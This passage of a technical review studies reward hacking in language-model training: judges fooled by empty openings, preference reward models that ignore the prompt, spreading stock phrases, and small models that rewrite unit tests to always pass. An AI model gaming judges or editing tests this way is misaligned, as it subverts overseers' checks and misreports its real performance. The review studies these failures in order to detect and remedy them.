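| Qwen3-VL-4B | 58.4 | 57.4 | 55.8 | 60.6 |

SDPO ended up below the untrained models, which Heakl and colleagues take as confirmation of leakage. But the drop could equally come from suppressed deliberation or an unsuitable setup. Testing for leakage would mean comparing performance on training problems and new ones, or checking whether the model can produce training answers without reasoning.

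The comparison with GRPO isn't fair, because CEPO used a learning rate five times as high. Since λ reaches zero after 25 steps, the second half of CEPO's training was GRPO with larger updates. Variants of CEPO that used truncated solutions instead of answers apparently had the same high rate but scored slightly below GRPO, so the rate alone probably doesn't explain the gain. A GRPO run at that rate would show how much the rate contributed.

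Those variants also show that the choice of contrast matters. The smaller model reached 42.0% when the self-teachers' contexts contained complete right and wrong solutions, and 43.4% when they contained only the answers. Two full solutions differ in wording, length and method as well as correctness, and the credit signal reflects all these differences.

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, apply the idea to whole reasoning steps. They measure how much a step s raises the log-probability of the right answer A, and subtract the average rise for M wrong answers:

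$$r = \log\frac{p(A \mid q, s)}{p(A \mid q)} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q, s)}{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q)}$$

where q is the question. They use four wrong answers, mostly sampled from the model. If a step about "working carefully" doubles the probability of every candidate answer, its reward is zero, whereas PMI with the right answer alone would give it 0.69. These rewards serve as labels for training a separate model that scores steps, so this method doesn't push a student towards a self-teacher's wording at all.

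The labels took 84% less time to produce than the standard approach, which finishes each partial solution many times and counts the successes. A scorer trained on them also did better on PRMBench, a benchmark for step scorers, scoring 58.8 compared with 38.8. But the method can still reward a step that just states the right answer, because that raises A far more than the alternatives. Lee and colleagues also found the rewards noisy for the first steps of a solution, when the model is still far from any answer. Adding the standard approach at the start gave slightly better results.

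Baumann and colleagues found that an attractive or a repulsive teacher alone changed the style of reasoning, even when the solution was wrong. This suggests that, in such a contrast, a pull towards the right solution and an equally strong push away from a wrong one should cancel most of the shared style and leave the differences in content. If the push is weaker, some of the confident style remains, and if it is stronger, the student may learn to hesitate for no reason. Adjusting the balance would not remove a choice that the student can't make without the solution.

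## Judges and reward models that credit answers to any question

Self-distillation takes its credit signal from the model's own probabilities. Many other training setups use a separate scorer, often a second language model that grades each response. These setups provide more direct evidence that training can make a model produce more text that ignores the prompt.

### A judge that accepted empty answers

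An LLM judge is a language model that grades responses. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a setup in which the judge receives the question, the response and a reference answer, and decides whether the response matches the reference. The response gets a reward of 1 if the judge decides it matches and 0 if not. Such a judge is useful when a simple program can't compare the answers, for example because they are explanations.

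Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 other questions, the trained model wrote only "Thought Process:" 94% of the time, and almost all its other responses were similar openings with nothing after them. The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct.

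This is a clear case of reward hacking, and it meets all four premises of the earlier argument. The reward was a proxy for correct answers, empty openings earned it, these openings didn't help answer any question, and training replaced real attempts with them. Before training, the model was almost certainly at least as accurate as a model that gives no answers.

This was a single run, so Zhao and colleagues also tested how easily other judges make the same mistake. They paired ten fixed responses, including a blank space, punctuation marks and short openings in several languages, with about 18,000 questions from five benchmarks. None of the ten contains an answer, so whenever a judge marks one correct, it is a false positive.

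| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| 7B judge trained on 160,000 graded responses | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus 20,000 truncated answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

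The general-purpose judges in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates may not hold for newer models. The rates also vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On school arithmetic, o1 had an average rate of 17.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 had 4.7%. On competition mathematics, o1 had 0.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 had 28.2%.

Clearer instructions are unlikely to be enough, because the general-purpose judges already had instructions to reject unclear or incomplete solutions. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 12.6% to 40.4%.

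### Repairing the judge

The last row of the table shows the repaired judge. Zhao and colleagues started with an existing set of 160,000 graded responses. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution, kept only its first sentence and labelled it wrong. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all 180,000 examples. The ten test responses did not appear among the truncated answers, so the judge learned something more general than a list of banned phrases.

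The judge trained with the truncated answers also didn't become too strict. Its agreement with human graders was 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.91 for the judge trained without them.

Most of the improvement, from 12.6% to 1.1%, seems to come from ordinary training as a judge on the original 160,000 examples, although the trained judges also used a different prompt. Adding the truncated answers removed most of the remaining 1.1%.

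Many of the truncated answers are specific to the prompt. One states that solving the problem requires finding the mode, median and average of the students' donations. CREDIT would favour this sentence over a stock opening because of that specificity, but the repaired judge rejects it because it contains no answer. For a judge with a reference answer, whether the text contains an answer is a better criterion than whether it is specific to the prompt.

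Zhao and colleagues don't report training a model against the repaired judge. A model trained this way could produce far more than ten responses, possibly including others that the judge wrongly accepts. The repair also targets the openings of solutions, so it may not protect against empty phrases that usually come at the end, such as a claim to have checked the result.

### Why hiding the question helped

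If a scorer rewards text that ignores the prompt, it seems natural to make the scorer pay more attention to the prompt. But when Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the judge's view, leaving only the response and the reference answer, there were far fewer false positives. These are the average rates for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct:

| Benchmark | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|
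| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| MATH (secondary-school mathematics) | 78.7% | 2.8% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject questions | 51.4% | 4.9% |
| NaturalReasoning (open-ended questions) | 62.3% | 50.1% |

Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that large judges solve the question themselves and compare their own answer with the reference. Suppose the question is 17 + 25, the reference answer is 42 and the response is a colon. The judge works out 42, sees that it matches the reference and outputs yes. Without the question, the judge has nothing to solve and has to look at the response. The explanation is tentative because the researchers sometimes saw Claude do this but rarely saw it in other models.

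If this explanation is right, the judge's score depended heavily on the question but too little on the response. Such a score can change from prompt to prompt and still give every response to a given prompt the same credit. The score needs to depend on how well the response answers the prompt.

Hiding the question is practical only when the reference answer contains everything the judge needs. Zhao and colleagues recommend it for mathematics but warn that open-ended answers often can't be compared without the question. The experiment counts only false positives, so it doesn't show how many correct answers the judge would reject without the question.

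### Splitting a reward by its dependence on the prompt

Preference reward models, which score responses without a reference answer, often do ignore the prompt. They learn from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer response y₁ to y₂ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

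where r is the reward model's score. A gap of 2 between the scores means an 88% chance that people prefer the first response. Since each pair usually appears with only one prompt, the reward model can fit its training data by learning which responses people tend to like, without checking whether they fit the prompt.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested how much a reward model built on Llama 3 8B relies on the prompt. They kept the pairs of responses the same but replaced the prompts with random ones from the model's training data. On average, the gap between the two responses' scores stayed close to its original value, so the model's preference in these pairs came mostly from the responses alone.

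They therefore split the reward into a prompt-free part, which is the same for a response under every prompt, and a prompt-related part. Their definition works with the gap Δr between two responses. The prompt-free gap Δr_free is the number that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x') - \Delta r_{\text{free}}\big)\Big] = \frac{1}{2}$$

Once Δr_free is subtracted, the reward model prefers each response half the time on average across prompts. The left side of the equation falls steadily as Δr_free rises, so repeatedly halving the search interval finds the solution without training another model.

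The prompt-free gap is less sensitive to odd prompts than a simple average. Suppose the gap is 0 under two prompts and 6 under a third, all with equal weight. The average is 2, while the prompt-free gap is 1.08. If the third gap were 60, the average would rise to 20, but the prompt-free gap only to 1.10. A single odd prompt can distort CREDIT's generic baseline much more than it distorts the prompt-free gap.

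The weights cause a different problem. Mao and colleagues weight each prompt by how likely it is to have led to the two responses. If only one prompt could plausibly have produced them, it gets nearly all the weight, and the equation counts the entire gap as prompt-free. If the responses are detailed proofs of the same theorem and one is wrong, the prompt-free part could include the preference for the correct proof, so "prompt-free" here does not mean input-generic.

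During training, Mao and colleagues update the reward model on pairs with a small prompt-free gap and put the others back for later. They report that this improves how well the model handles new prompts. They treat a large prompt-free gap as a sign of prejudice, but some general preferences are sound. For example, garbled text is a bad response to almost any prompt.

### Recovering the prompt from the response

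Another approach measures how much a response reveals about its prompt, much like the 2015 reranking method that favoured chat replies from which one could guess the message. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, trained a decoder to do this. It takes features of the response and predicts the prompt's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside Llama-3-8B. The score is the squared prediction error:

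$$s(x, y) = \|D(y) - e(x)\|^2$$

Here D(y) is the decoder's prediction and e(x) is the actual embedding. A low error means the response reveals a lot about its prompt. Lu and colleagues trained the decoder on 20,000 prompts with four responses each. The responses to a prompt share its content but differ in style, so the decoder learns to rely on content.

Lu and colleagues tested the decoder on 300 responses and rewritten versions that were longer or more flattering. The decoder gave the original a lower error 87.7% of the time. But between responses that people had preferred and ones they had rejected, it favoured the preferred response only 48.7% of the time, no better than chance. The decoder is therefore useful for detecting padding and flattery, but not for separating good answers from bad ones on the same topic. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour answers that are relevant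 but wrong.

They therefore used it only as a correction to a preference reward model. They changed the training loss so that the model learns roughly the usual reward minus a multiple of s. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. Most of the gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose from 82.9% to 89.9%. Accuracy on safety fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, even though the method switches the correction off in extreme cases. A refusal often contains little of the prompt's content, so the decoder tends to give it a high error even when refusing is right.

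The gains were smaller when the reward model chose the best of eight responses. Its choices beat GPT-4's responses 41.0% of the time with or without the correction, though the correction raised the length-adjusted win rate from 48.3% to 49.9%. Choosing among eight responses is also a much easier test than hundreds of training steps, during which a language model can search for text that the reward model overrates.

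### Patterns that spread during training

Some corrections target biases that developers already know about. For example, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that reduces how much information about length, flattery or formatting a reward model's internal representation contains. But training can also find patterns that developers did not anticipate.

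Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, observed this in two tasks, replying to counselling patients and writing short stories. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on the score from a preference reward model. The reward kept rising, but scores on external benchmarks peaked and then fell:

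| | Counselling (MindEval) | Stories (EQ-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 58.9 |
| Reward only, steps 150–200 | 3.39 | 56.0 |
| With changing penalties, steps 150–200 | 3.84 | 60.8 |

If the benchmark is a fair measure of quality, this is reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues define it, because a later version of the model has a higher reward but lower quality. Language models also grade the counselling benchmark, but the decline appeared with three different graders.

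Certain patterns spread to most responses as the reward rose. On 1,000 counselling conversations outside the training data, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. Nearly all the stories ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. The reward model never scored the model's reasoning, yet the share of reasoning traces that named the online forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

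As in GRPO, training gives no net reinforcement to wording that all the responses to a prompt share, but this does little to stop a pattern from spreading. If four of sixteen responses begin with "Okay" and score slightly higher for it, training keeps reinforcing that opening until nearly every response has it.

An "Okay" is harmless in a single reply, so the drop in quality partly reflects repetition. About half the fall in the counselling score came from the category for natural, varied language, which dropped from 3.29 to 2.52. Clinical accuracy and competence fell only slightly, from 3.66 to 3.54.

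The remedy, Dynalize, looks for such patterns during training. Every five steps, another language model reads 32 recent responses and may add to a list one penalty for a pattern that the reward model seems to reward. A judge then checks every new response against the list, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5. Dynalize removes a penalty once its pattern no longer appears. It can only respond to patterns that have already started to spread, so in counselling, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose as before until Dynalize added a penalty for it.

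Baldo and colleagues also tried a repair similar to the one for LLM judges. They added about 15,000 pairs to the counselling reward model's original 30,000. In each new pair, one response was good and triggered no penalty, while the other triggered at least one. They then trained a new language model against the improved reward model. Benchmark scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and most of the patterns were new. This is reason to doubt that the repaired LLM judge would stay reliable if a model were trained against it, although its task is easier because it has a reference answer. Others can't repeat the counselling experiments exactly, because the data and the reward model are private.

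### A habit that passes any test

A grading program can also credit any response if a model can change how the program checks answers. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used GRPO to train two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard programming problems. A solution earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed all the tests. Wu and Tang deliberately let the models overwrite the test function but never suggested doing so.

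Both models went through the same three stages in five runs each. At first they often rewrote the tests, but kept real checks that their own programs failed. After about ten steps they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. From around step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with lines that print a message and always pass. This soon became their main behaviour.

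The trick works on any problem, because a test that checks nothing passes any program that runs. Once the trick became habitual, a high reward no longer indicated a correct solution. Both models had solved few of these problems, so the trick probably replaced mostly failed attempts, and accuracy may have fallen much less than reward rose.

Whether the models settled into rewriting tests depended on how much reward they could earn by solving the problems. On easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding solutions and never went back to rewriting tests, but the weaker Llama model did go back. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, both models switched to rewriting tests sooner. *RAGEN-2* gives weak rewards a similar role in template collapse, but the generic text in that case earns no extra reward, while in Wu and Tang's experiments it earns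 full reward.

Wu and Tang point out that the simplest fix is to stop models from editing the tests. They allowed edits so that they could study the behaviour, which was easy to identify because rewritten tests are visible in the response.

### What a swap of prompts would reveal

These scorers all grade a finished response, and training reinforces whole responses that score higher. A useless phrase that raises the score can therefore keep spreading until nearly every response contains it, as "Thought Process:" did. In self-distillation, training stops making a phrase more likely once the model gives it the same probability as the self-teacher does, so the collapse under an LLM judge is weak evidence that SDPO would collapse in the same way.

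The swap test also works differently for each scorer:

| Scorer | What it scores | What training reinforces | Would a swap expose the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-teacher in SDPO | Each token, with the feedback in view | Tokens that the feedback makes more likely | Partly, because the feedback may reveal the original problem |
| LLM judge | A response, with the reference answer in view | Responses the judge accepts | Probably only if the reference answer changes too |
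| Preference reward model | A response to a prompt | Responses with above-average scores | Yes, but it would also flag sound general preferences |
| Editable tests | A program and its test results | Programs that appear to pass | Yes, if the rewritten tests come along with the program |

With an LLM judge, the usual swap could give the wrong result because it changes the question but keeps the reference answer. If the judge solves the new question itself, its answer will not match the old reference, and it will reject the empty response. The judge would then seem to credit the response only on the original question. Changing the question and the reference together avoids this, and the false-positive tests do so by testing the same empty response on thousands of question–answer pairs.

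When a program can edit its tests, running it against a different problem's tests is a good way to detect cheating. A correct solution to the original problem should fail those tests, but a program that replaces them with empty ones will pass for any problem.

To test a preference reward model for this, one could score the same stories with and without the word "galactic", under both their own prompts and unrelated ones. If the word adds about the same amount to the score each time, the reward model credits it regardless of the prompt. Baldo and colleagues don't report this test. One would also have to count how often the word appears across many responses, because a reward model that scores one story at a time can't detect repetition across stories.
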